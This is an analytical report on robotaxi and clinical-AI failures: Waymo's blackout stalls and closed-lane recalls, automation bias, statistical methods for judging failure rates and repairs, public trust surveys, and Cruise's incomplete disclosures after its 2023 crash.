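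SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. According to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026), city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The 1,500 may therefore be a count of stoppages rather than cars, since one car could have stalled several times.

People at the scene had to remove more than 60 of the cars. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The company's emergency hotline failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that, from July 2026, a California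 law required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

Remote assistance works well when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout, hundreds of cars need the same help at once. In this example, 70 assistants serve 3,000 cars, and the other figures are invented. If each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, the 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If each car requests help once an hour on a normal day, the assistants receive 50 requests a minute, and cars hardly wait.

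If 600 of the cars enter a blackout, each has to send a request after every three minutes of driving. The other 2,400 cars still send 40 requests a minute, which leaves 100 answers a minute for the 600. Each of the 600 therefore gets an answer only every six minutes, so it drives for three minutes and waits for three. At any moment, about 300 cars are blocking the road.

If each car sent a request only after every ten minutes of driving, the same 600 cars would send about 60 requests a minute and the queue would nearly disappear. Waymo's main fix takes this approach by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer requests. This is sensible, but it also removes a human check, so Waymo should be able to show that cars make no more mistakes at those intersections than before. Alternatively, one assistant could confirm the blackout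 for every car in the district.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. That is mostly right, though the software determined when a car requested help. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who handles each car separately may tell one to move while the car in front of it is still waiting for instructions.

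At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but wouldn't say how many assistants it had added. City supervisors also worried that some assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference, which is plausible, since the distance would add only a tenth of a second to a wait of several minutes.

### Drivers and clinicians as the backup

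Other systems hand the decision to someone who is already there but may need time to understand the situation. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

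Drivers would probably react faster in an emergency, so the longest reaction times don't show what would happen just before a crash. But holding the wheel is easier than knowing how to steer. A warning timed for the average driver will leave too little time for many others, so it has to come early enough for slow drivers.

A clinician usually has more time but may trust the software too much. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong:

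| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The gap somewhat overstates the harm, because right suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The radiologists were also choosing among several categories, so some errors may have been small. Still, a doctor who signs off on every AI result is a weaker safeguard than the same doctor reading the images alone.

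This matters most in unusual conditions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, but is right 95% of the time when given correct software advice and 40% of the time when given wrong advice. If the software is right in 90% of ordinary cases, the doctor's accuracy rises to about 90%. If a new scanner cuts the software's accuracy to 50%, the doctor's accuracy falls to about 68%, which is worse than working alone. The advice does more harm than good once the software is right less than about 73% of the time, and the doctor may have no way to tell that this has happened.

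A hospital can reduce the problem by asking doctors to record their own reading before they see the software's, at least for a sample of cases. This takes longer, but it lets the hospital measure how often doctors change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's reading. Displaying the software's confidence may not help, because in the psychiatric triage tests described earlier, chatbots expressed confidence even when they underrated an emergency.

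### Stop, ask, defer or refuse

A system that detects a problem can stop, ask for information and then continue, defer the decision to a person, or refuse to give an answer:

| Fallback | Suitable when | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The car is moving slowly and isn't in anyone's way | Collisions from behind, blocked ambulances |
| Ask | Waiting is safe and few others are asking | A wrong answer, or a queue |
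| Defer | The person has time, information and an independent view | A late response, or agreement with a bad suggestion |
| Refuse | The patient can get an answer elsewhere | Delayed care, or none |

Stopping is often the best choice immediately after a collision, as it would have been for the Cruise taxi in San Francisco. But a car that stops in its lane on a freeway may cause another crash. Smith asks whether pausing in a lane to wait for help counts as the safe stop that a Level 4 car must be able to make. It shouldn't count if the car is blocking a fire station or standing in fast traffic.

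People nearby also need a quick way to move a stopped car. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo car was in the way of emergency crews. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in after about 30 seconds and needed nearly a minute more to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo says the whole episode took less than three minutes. That is fairly good, but it depended on an officer being free to help, and three minutes is a long time for someone who is bleeding. Texas has since tightened its rules to require emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

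Asking a person for help is safest when the car can safely wait for an answer. A car stopped for a school bus can stay there until it has strong evidence that it may go. But waiting at a dark intersection becomes more dangerous over time, so the software needs a time limit and a fallback if nobody answers, such as pulling over before the intersection.

A system should defer to a person only if that person could realistically do better. A driver two seconds from a stopped car has too little time, so the system should already be braking when it sounds the alarm. A radiologist with a blurred X-ray can often do better by ordering another one.

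Medical software can create problems for patients by refusing to give a diagnosis, even though refusing avoids a wrong one. A refusal can send a patient on a needless trip to a specialist, as happened in Thailand when software rejected retinal photographs. With a chatbot, a refusal can be worse than an imperfect answer. A chatbot that can't diagnose the woman with the aching jaw should still tell her to call an ambulance.

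## Measuring failure rates and checking repairs

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in April and May 2026. The company updated its software in June, and 11 more entries followed in October and early November. These counts don't show whether the update helped, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars met in either period. The risk at each closure fell by more than 80% if the cars met five times as many closures in the autumn, but hardly changed if they met the same number.

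### Choosing what to divide by

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail. Miles are the usual denominator for cars, and they suit crashes that could happen almost anywhere. For a failure that needs a particular condition, the right denominator is exposure to that condition, such as road closures passed, stopped school buses met, minutes driven into low sun, or X-rays taken on a new scanner. Otherwise the rate changes whenever exposure does. If a fleet stops using freeways at night, when crews do much of their roadwork, it will drive into fewer closures per million miles even though the software is the same.

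Counting closures from a car's own log can understate the failure rate, because the car doesn't log closures it fails to recognise. Suppose a fleet encounters 1,000 closures and recognises 950 of them. It enters 3 of those 950 and 20 of the 50 it didn't recognise. The rate calculated from the log is 3 in 950 (0.3%), but the true rate is 23 in 1,000 (2.3%). Investigators can avoid this error by comparing the cars' routes with the road agency's closure schedule. Emergency closures aren't on the schedule, so someone has to check a random sample of video to find them.

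How encounters are counted also matters. The 13 spring entries happened on only three dates, with seven on May 18. Cars with the same software will tend to respond the same way to the same row of cones, so several entries in one night may be little more than one piece of evidence. Similarly, one car correctly passing 300 different closures is much better evidence of success than 300 cars passing the same one.

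### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet passes *n* closures and enters none of them. The true rate could still be above zero. If the chance of entering each closure is *p*, and the encounters are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the answer is

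*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 300 closures without an entry, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 closures. Any failures raise the limit:

| Failures in *n* encounters | Upper 95% limit | Limit for 3,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1 in 1,000 |
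| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 2.6 in 1,000 |

The rule assumes that future encounters will resemble past ones and that the software stays the same. Strictly speaking, an update restarts the count for any behaviour it might affect, which is a problem for a company that updates its cars every few weeks.

California requires manufacturers of light-duty autonomous vehicles to complete 50,000 miles at each phase of testing, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). If a car drives that far without a crash, its crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles. Human drivers have only a few police-reported crashes per million miles, so the car could still crash far more often than a person. And if construction zones make up 0.1% of its miles, it has driven just 50 miles in them. Testing over this distance can expose common faults,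 but finding rare ones takes much more driving or a different kind of test.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The latest published comparison comes from Waymo, which claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

In its published comparisons with human drivers, Waymo counts the driverless-car crashes it reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and divides them by driverless miles. It takes the human crash rate from police records for the areas where it operates, then adjusts it for crashes not reported to the police and for the streets where its cars drive most. These adjustments are sensible, since city streets have more crashes per mile than rural highways, but they can be disputed.

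A 95% reduction can be based on very few crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had two. The 95% confidence interval for a count of two is about 0.2 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 82% to 99%, which is still a large improvement.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, which matters if the question is whether a robotaxi drives better than a sober person in a new car. But this can't explain most of the gap. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30% of US road deaths. If they accounted for the same share of serious crashes and Waymo left those out of the benchmark, a 95% reduction would become 93%. For the whole difference to be an error, Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate would have to be 20 times too high.

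Koopman has long argued that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to show that its cars cause fewer deaths. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it beats the average, and more if any deaths occurred. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026, but across many software versions. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, though this is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

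A more important weakness in unusual conditions is that crash rates miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused a crash. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* notes that none of the spring entries into closed lanes led to a collision or an injury, and Waymo told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that none of the autumn ones did either. The comparison with human drivers would have missed all of them.

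### Safer overall, worse in one condition

Even when a rare condition does cause crashes, the overall rate can hide them. Here are invented figures for a fleet and for human drivers on the same roads:

| | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Fleet crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | 99.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Construction zone | 0.1% | 10 | 40 |
| All miles | 100% | 4.01 | 1.04 |

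The fleet has 74% fewer crashes overall but four times as many in construction zones. Its rate of 40 crashes per million miles in those zones adds only 0.04 to the overall rate, because the cars drive so little there. A company could lower its overall rate further by improving ordinary driving without making construction zones any safer.

Such a weakness takes many miles of driving to detect. After 10 million miles, the fleet has driven 10,000 miles in construction zones. The expected number of crashes there is 0.4, and there is a 67% chance that none has happened. The fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles in total for the expected number of crashes in construction zones to reach ten.

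The fleet's overall failure rate matters most to a passenger choosing between the taxi and a human driver, and it favours the taxi. A road worker's risk depends on the failure rate in construction zones, however safe the taxi is on the rest of the trip.

### Two recalls for closed lanes

Waymo's first recall report to NHTSA, as amended on July 2, covers the spring. Rivers gives most of the autumn dates, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, adds the November software update:

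| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries in Phoenix, past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the entries and restricts freeway driving until it has put new measures in place |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
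| June 8 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall (26E035), which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs the new software |
| June 25 | The cars begin to return to freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries |
| November 6 | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
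| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall (26E086), which covers 4,488 vehicles |

The first repair had to address at least two kinds of failure: the missed ramp signs in Phoenix and the entries between cones in the Bay Area. The seven Bay Area cars may not all have failed at the same step, and Waymo left the cause field blank in its recall report.

Some of the June changes, including slower driving and a better response to emergency vehicles, worked only after the software had detected a possible construction zone, so they don't help a car that doesn't recognise the cones. On November 6, a Waymo car tried to pass the rolling roadblock described earlier, on Interstate 280, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The better response to emergency vehicles wouldn't necessarily have helped there, because better behaviour around police cars in construction zones doesn't guarantee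 better behaviour around them elsewhere.

The day before, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These entries are probably among the eight in the table. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* dates them a few days later, which would place them after Waymo's November 6 update, but Potter, like the Associated Press, gives November 5.

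California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the entries kept recurring in places where people were working. It told KQED that the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter reports that the company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". "Isolated" is hard to accept because the November 9 entries came three days after an update meant to reduce exposure, though the episodes may have involved few separate closures.

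The second recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, while the first covered only the fifth. Some of the autumn entries may therefore have involved cars that the first recall didn't cover, although a company that knows about a weakness should check for it in its next system. As of late November, Waymo was still working on a lasting remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

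### What could have exposed the problem sooner

In April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve how its cars detected and responded to closures. Within a month, seven cars entered closed lanes. This first warning, in May, was already good evidence that a repair based on one set of incidents wouldn't cover the next.

Scenario simulation could have widened the search by letting a developer vary a virtual freeway closure. Five cone spacings, four kinds of lighting, three types of closure, ten traffic speeds and six nearby hazards make 3,600 combinations. The hazards deserve particular attention because Waymo blamed the way its software ranked them. If the updated software enters the closed lane in 36 of the 3,600 runs, and 30 of those have a slow truck in the open lane, the developer knows what to fix. But that 1% failure rate isn't an estimate of the rate on the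 road, because the developer chose the mix of scenes. Successful runs also can't rule out a failure that depends on something missing from the simulator, such as a knocked-over cone.

Waymo could replay the recorded sensor data from all 13 spring entries through the new software to see whether it recognises each closure, and how early. Passing this test is necessary, but it is weak evidence of a general repair if engineers tuned the software on the same 13 recordings. Developing the repair on the Phoenix entries and testing it on the Bay Area ones would be more convincing. The replay should also include thousands of drives through open lanes, since a car that brakes on a freeway for a closure that isn't there may get hit from behind.

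Replay tests perception better than it tests driving. In the recording, the car goes between the cones. If the new software would have kept the car in its lane, the rest of the recording shows the road from the wrong position. From that point on, a simulator has to generate what the sensors would have picked up.

Replay can also measure how narrowly the software succeeds, which gives much more information than counting failures. Suppose a car must recognise a closure at least 70 metres away to stay out of it safely. The old software recognises closures at an average of 150 metres, with a standard deviation of 40. If the distances follow a bell curve, the software recognises about 2.3% of closures too late. An update that raises the average to 190 metres, with the same standard deviation, cuts this to about 0.13%. A hundred closures are enough to measure each average to within about 8 metres,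 whereas the rule of three requires 3,000 encounters without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. However, the worst failures may have a different cause, such as a sign the software never recognises at any distance, and then the bell curve will greatly underestimate the failure rate.

The next step is staged release, in which a few cars get the update or return to freeways before the rest. Waymo generally expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It isn't clear how many cars went back to freeways on June 25, but every driverless vehicle had the new software four days later.

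Suppose the repaired software still enters 1 in 1,000 closures, and each car meets one closure a night. With 100 cars on freeways, the company has only about a 50% chance of seeing an entry in the first week, and it takes 30 nights to reach 95%. With 2,000 cars, it should expect two entries on the first night. A small fleet needs just as many encounters to reveal the fault, but it gives engineers time to investigate the first entry before there are many more. Trained drivers behind the wheel can also prevent an entry from becoming a crash.

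A staged release works only if the company decides beforehand what will make it halt the release. For closed lanes, a single entry seems reason enough, because crews may be working behind the cones and Waymo already knew about the problem. Under that rule, Waymo would have taken its cars off the freeways after the first of the eight autumn entries, and the three on November 9 wouldn't have happened.

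The final check is to compare failure rates before and after a repair, but these rates are easy to misread. Companies usually make repairs after an unusually bad period, so the next few weeks would tend to look better even if the repair did nothing, an effect called regression to the mean. Seasonal changes in roadwork can also affect the rates. The best comparison is between cars with and without the update on the same freeways on the same nights, but leaving a known fault in driverless cars would be hard to justify. Engineers could instead run the older software in the background of updated cars, without letting it control them, and record where it would have gone.

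The public accounts of the second recall mention no entries between June 25 and October 1, a period of 98 days. In the spring, there were three days with entries in a little over five weeks, even though Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time. At that pace, the summer would have had about eight such days, so a summer with none would have been good evidence that the repair helped. It would not have shown that the repair fixed the problem, because the rule of three would still put the upper limit on the rate at 3 days with entries in 98, or about one a month.

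The calculation is more useful with closures in the denominator. With invented exposure figures, the real counts could look like this:

| | Closures met | Entries | Entries per 1,000 closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | 2,000 | 13 | 6.5 |
| October and November | 10,000 | 11 | 1.1 |

In this case the repair would have cut the rate by 83%, and California could still reasonably have found the remaining risk too high. About 460 closures without a failure would have ruled out the old rate of 6.5 per 1,000. Showing that the new rate was below 1 in 1,000 would have taken 3,000 such closures, or more if they were very similar to one another. NHTSA needs the same kind of exposure figures for its query into whether Waymo's school-bus repair was adequate.

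The November 6 update shows why reports should include both the number of closure entries per million miles and the chance of entering each closure a car encounters. A measure that keeps cars away from closures lowers the first rate but may leave the second unchanged. California wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and it has given no timeline. There doesn't appear to be a public numerical standard for "reliably". Setting an acceptable entry rate per closure and a minimum number of different closures would make the decision much easier to check.

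### Checking repairs to clinical software

Replay is easier in medicine, because an X-ray doesn't change when new software reads it. A hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored images and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 500 cancers and the new one misses 40. The new version may have caught 25 of the old misses but missed 15 cancers that the old version caught. Someone should review those 15. If most of them come from one scanner, the update has shifted missed cancers to a different group of patients.

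Testing each group separately takes a lot of cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 138 patients who have the disease:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

If 2% of patients have the disease and 5% of patients belong to the group in question, the hospital has to collect results from about 138,000 patients. The hip-fracture model's 90% sensitivity for subtle fractures was measured on only 38 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Hospitals can pool their cases to get larger samples, provided they also record the scanner and software version. Otherwise, pooling may hide the difference they are looking for.

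After an update, drift monitoring checks whether performance is changing over time, but it can be slow when it relies on confirmed diagnoses. Suppose a hospital has ten true cases a month, and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Over six months, the expected number of misses rises from 6 to 12. Even then, an alarm set at 11 misses would detect the fall only 68% of the time, and it would go off about 3% of the time if nothing had changed.

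Tracking a system's inputs and outputs, such as the weekly count of sepsis alerts, gives faster signals. For software that reads medical images, these measures include image brightness and the shares of images it rejects and flags. A change in them doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, but it is a good reason to have specialists review a sample of cases. The same review is warranted after a hospital recalibrates a risk score.

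Developers also need a way to make repairs without waiting for the FDA to review each one. Since 2022, US law has let the agency authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the developer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The developer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the authorised plan. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its X-ray software for new scanners if the new version passes a specified test.

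The main strength of this arrangement is that the developer commits to a pass mark before seeing the results. However, a test with too few cases can still pass software that falls short of the mark. Suppose the plan requires the software to catch at least 85% of collapsed lungs on images from a new scanner, and the developer tests it on 20 cases. Software with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass 41% of the time, and software with a true sensitivity of 70% would pass 11% of the time. With 200 cases, the 80% version would pass only about 5% of the time. A plan should therefore specify the number of cases from each scanner and patient group, as well as the score the software has to reach.

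## Reporting failures and what the reports do to public trust

Engineers can use failure rates to judge a repair, but few members of the public see those rates. Most people learn about failures, such as a robotaxi driving in a closed lane or software missing a diagnosis, from the news or from someone they know. These accounts affect their trust, meaning their willingness to rely on a system. Trust is distinct from trustworthiness, which is whether relying on the system is a good idea.

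People can trust a system more or less than its safety warrants. Suppose a robotaxi is safer than a human driver in clear weather but more dangerous in fog. Someone who refuses to ride in it on a sunny day trusts it too little, and someone who rides in it in fog trusts it too much. A good report on its failures in fog would change only the second person's behaviour. A report that frightened both people would stop the second from riding in fog, but the first would still refuse to ride on sunny days.

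No published study appears to have tested whether failure reports improve such decisions. The evidence is mostly about blame and trust in general.

### Surveys on self-driving cars

Four recent surveys asked Americans about riding in self-driving cars: Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), a YouGov poll, TBD National Center's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, and US motoring club AAA's 2025 survey, which Puma describes in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

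| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | 23% at least somewhat comfortable riding in a driverless car, 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| TBD National Center | 8,567 people in the US | 25% somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in one |
| YouGov, August 2025 | 1,002 US adults | 11% comfortable in a driverless taxi in any conditions, 29% only in good weather, 53% never |
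| AAA, 2025 | US drivers | 13% would trust riding in one, about 60% afraid to |

Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. About a quarter of people say they would be comfortable with a self-driving car, but only about half as many say they would trust one.

YouGov's question about the weather is the most useful here because answers to it show that many people's trust already depends on conditions. Neiss describes a similar result from an April 2026 survey of 666 US adults, who were least comfortable in snow or ice. Their caution seems reasonable because snow can impair cameras and lidar.

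It isn't clear whether trust is rising. AAA's figure of 13% was up from 9% a year earlier, and Broderick (2026) suggested in October that Americans may be becoming more open to the cars, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. But AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell over those six years, while comfort with automated trains and subways rose. That study is better evidence on the long-term trend because it used a probability-based sample and the same questions every summer, though it covered only drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation.

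Only 5% of Americans have ridden in a driverless car, so nearly everyone else's trust depends on second-hand information. In the TBD National Center survey, people who had ridden in one were about three times as likely to be comfortable riding alone as people who hadn't. Some of that gap must exist because people who are already comfortable with the cars are more likely to try one.

### Surveys on AI in medicine

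Malcom's *Adults don't trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm* reports that in a 2023 survey, 65.8% of US adults had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool wouldn't harm them. Scimex's *Most patients don't trust that AI will be used safely* puts the sample at about 2,000 and adds that average trust in the health care system was only just over 5 on a scale from 0 to 12. People who trusted the system more also trusted its use of AI more, so part of the apparent distrust of AI is distrust of hospitals and insurers. There doesn't appear to be a published repeat of this survey, so the trend is unknown.

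A more recent study asked people to choose between medical visits that differed in how they used AI. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%, and FDA approval also raised it, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026). But the AI's accuracy mattered most, more than having a human involved, as University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* also reports. This is encouraging because it suggests that people will use evidence about trustworthiness if they are given it.

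Distrust can also make a system less accurate. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes an experiment in which people reported the symptoms of a fictional illness. Those who thought they were writing to an AI tool gave lower-quality descriptions than those who thought they were writing to a doctor. A chatbot that does well on complete case descriptions could therefore give worse advice to the people who trust it least.

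### Opinion before and after a fatal crash

Uber's crash in Tempe in March 2018 comes close to a natural experiment, because AAA surveyed drivers shortly before and again after it. In January 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear was falling and that 20 million more US drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year before. After the crash, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (Automotive Fleet, 2019) reported that the share afraid to ride in one had risen from 63% in 2017 to more than 70%.

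If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, a rise of seven points or more is unlikely to be chance. The surveys are weaker evidence that the Tempe crash caused the rise, because there was no comparison group and a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver assistance was in the news the same month. By 2025 the share had fallen back to about 60%, even though the Cruise crash had happened in between.

Local news of failures doesn't necessarily leave a city less trusting than other cities. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll by an advocacy group in which 36% of people in Austin considered self-driving vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses in Austin, but the cities differ in other ways, so the poll can't show how reports of those incidents affected opinion there.

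### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

Experiments can isolate the effect of seeing an error, as Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues did in a 2015 series on "algorithm aversion". Participants chose whether a statistical model or a person would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

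Later work limits how far this result applies. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People in those experiments generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail. So people may lose confidence in algorithms quickly after seeing them fail, rather than dislike them in general.

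Dietvorst's participants saw the model's good forecasts as well as its bad ones, but people who read news stories about robotaxis in closed lanes don't read about the closures the cars handled correctly. Including those closures might soften readers' reactions, although the participants lost confidence in the model even after seeing its full record.

Accuracy figures may at least change how people assign blame. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises a mock malpractice experiment about a radiologist who missed a finding. Potential jurors held the radiologist more liable if AI had flagged it, and less liable if they also saw data on the AI's precision.

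### Who gets the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes, people tend to blame the human more. The Tempe crash fits this pattern, since the official probable cause was the safety driver's inattention.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked 299 people, nearly all in the UK, to read a story about a patient harmed by medical care. The story attributed the harm to AI, a doctor, or both. Participants held the hospital most responsible when the story blamed AI alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when it blamed both (5.10), and least when it blamed a doctor alone (4.67). The gap between AI alone and a doctor alone is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a change of a few words in a story. Participants also said they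 would be more likely to sue when AI was involved.

A second experiment with 602 people varied how the doctor and the AI worked together:

| Who made the decision | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviewed its output | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| A doctor, combining the AI's output with an independent assessment | 4.87 | 4.09 |
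| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

Only the doctor's independent assessment clearly reduced the blame. Having a doctor review the AI's output, as many hospitals do, made no statistically significant difference compared with AI alone. These are reactions to stories, and far fewer people sue than say they would.

Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. This is good advice if doctors make their own assessments. If they mostly approve what the software suggests, presenting it this way raises trust without making the care more reliable. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms would also have appeared to be collaborating with the software.

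The American Medical Association argued in a November 2026 brief that developers and health systems, as well as physicians, should answer for their part in clinical AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The association represents doctors and so has an interest in arguing this, but the view is sensible, because a doctor can't check the training data or set the hospital's alarm threshold.

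### What Cruise left out

A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Cruise addressed a fault in its software with a recall the next month, but what the company told people about the incident was a separate problem. Most of the details come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise published in January 2024.

The first news stories blamed the taxi and left out the human driver who had hit the woman first. Cruise had video that proved them wrong, and its executives concentrated on correcting them. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the taxi seemed to have moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had that information before the company briefed officials later that day:

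| Audience | What Cruise showed | Did Cruise mention the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second video that ended around the moment of impact | No |
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | The full video, which didn't play through, then a copy within three hours | No |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled the full video, but the agency said the footage ended at the first stop | No |
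| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video | Yes, according to Cruise staff |

Cruise's staff planned to play the video at their meeting with NHTSA and wait for questions. Their preparation notes show that a company lawyer considered the taxi's movement the "biggest issue candidly". When the video stalled, no one from Cruise described the part the regulators had missed.

Cruise gave reporters a worse account. Shortly after midnight, its communications staff, who didn't yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement that the taxi "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The taxi had stopped, but only for a fraction of a second. Cruise kept giving reporters that statement after its leaders had discussed the dragging, and didn't stop until October 13. Its communications chief argued that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press.

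Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA asks for "post-crash details" on the form. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, but a lawyer who worked on the draft knew. In the second, Cruise said there were no updates. Cruise finally included the dragging on November 3, after its owner, General Motors, urged it to.

By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. NHTSA's *Consent Order* later imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities commission fined it another $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors' Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines, which total about 0.02% of the nearly $10 billion that IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*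 reports General Motors had spent on the company.

It is hard to say how much of this was punishment for concealment. The DMV accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, but Newsday reported that California's regulators also considered the cars a danger to the public. When GM (2024) ended its funding for the robotaxis that December, it blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The concealment probably contributed to that decision, since it had led to Cruise losing its main market for driverless rides, but it may not have been decisive.

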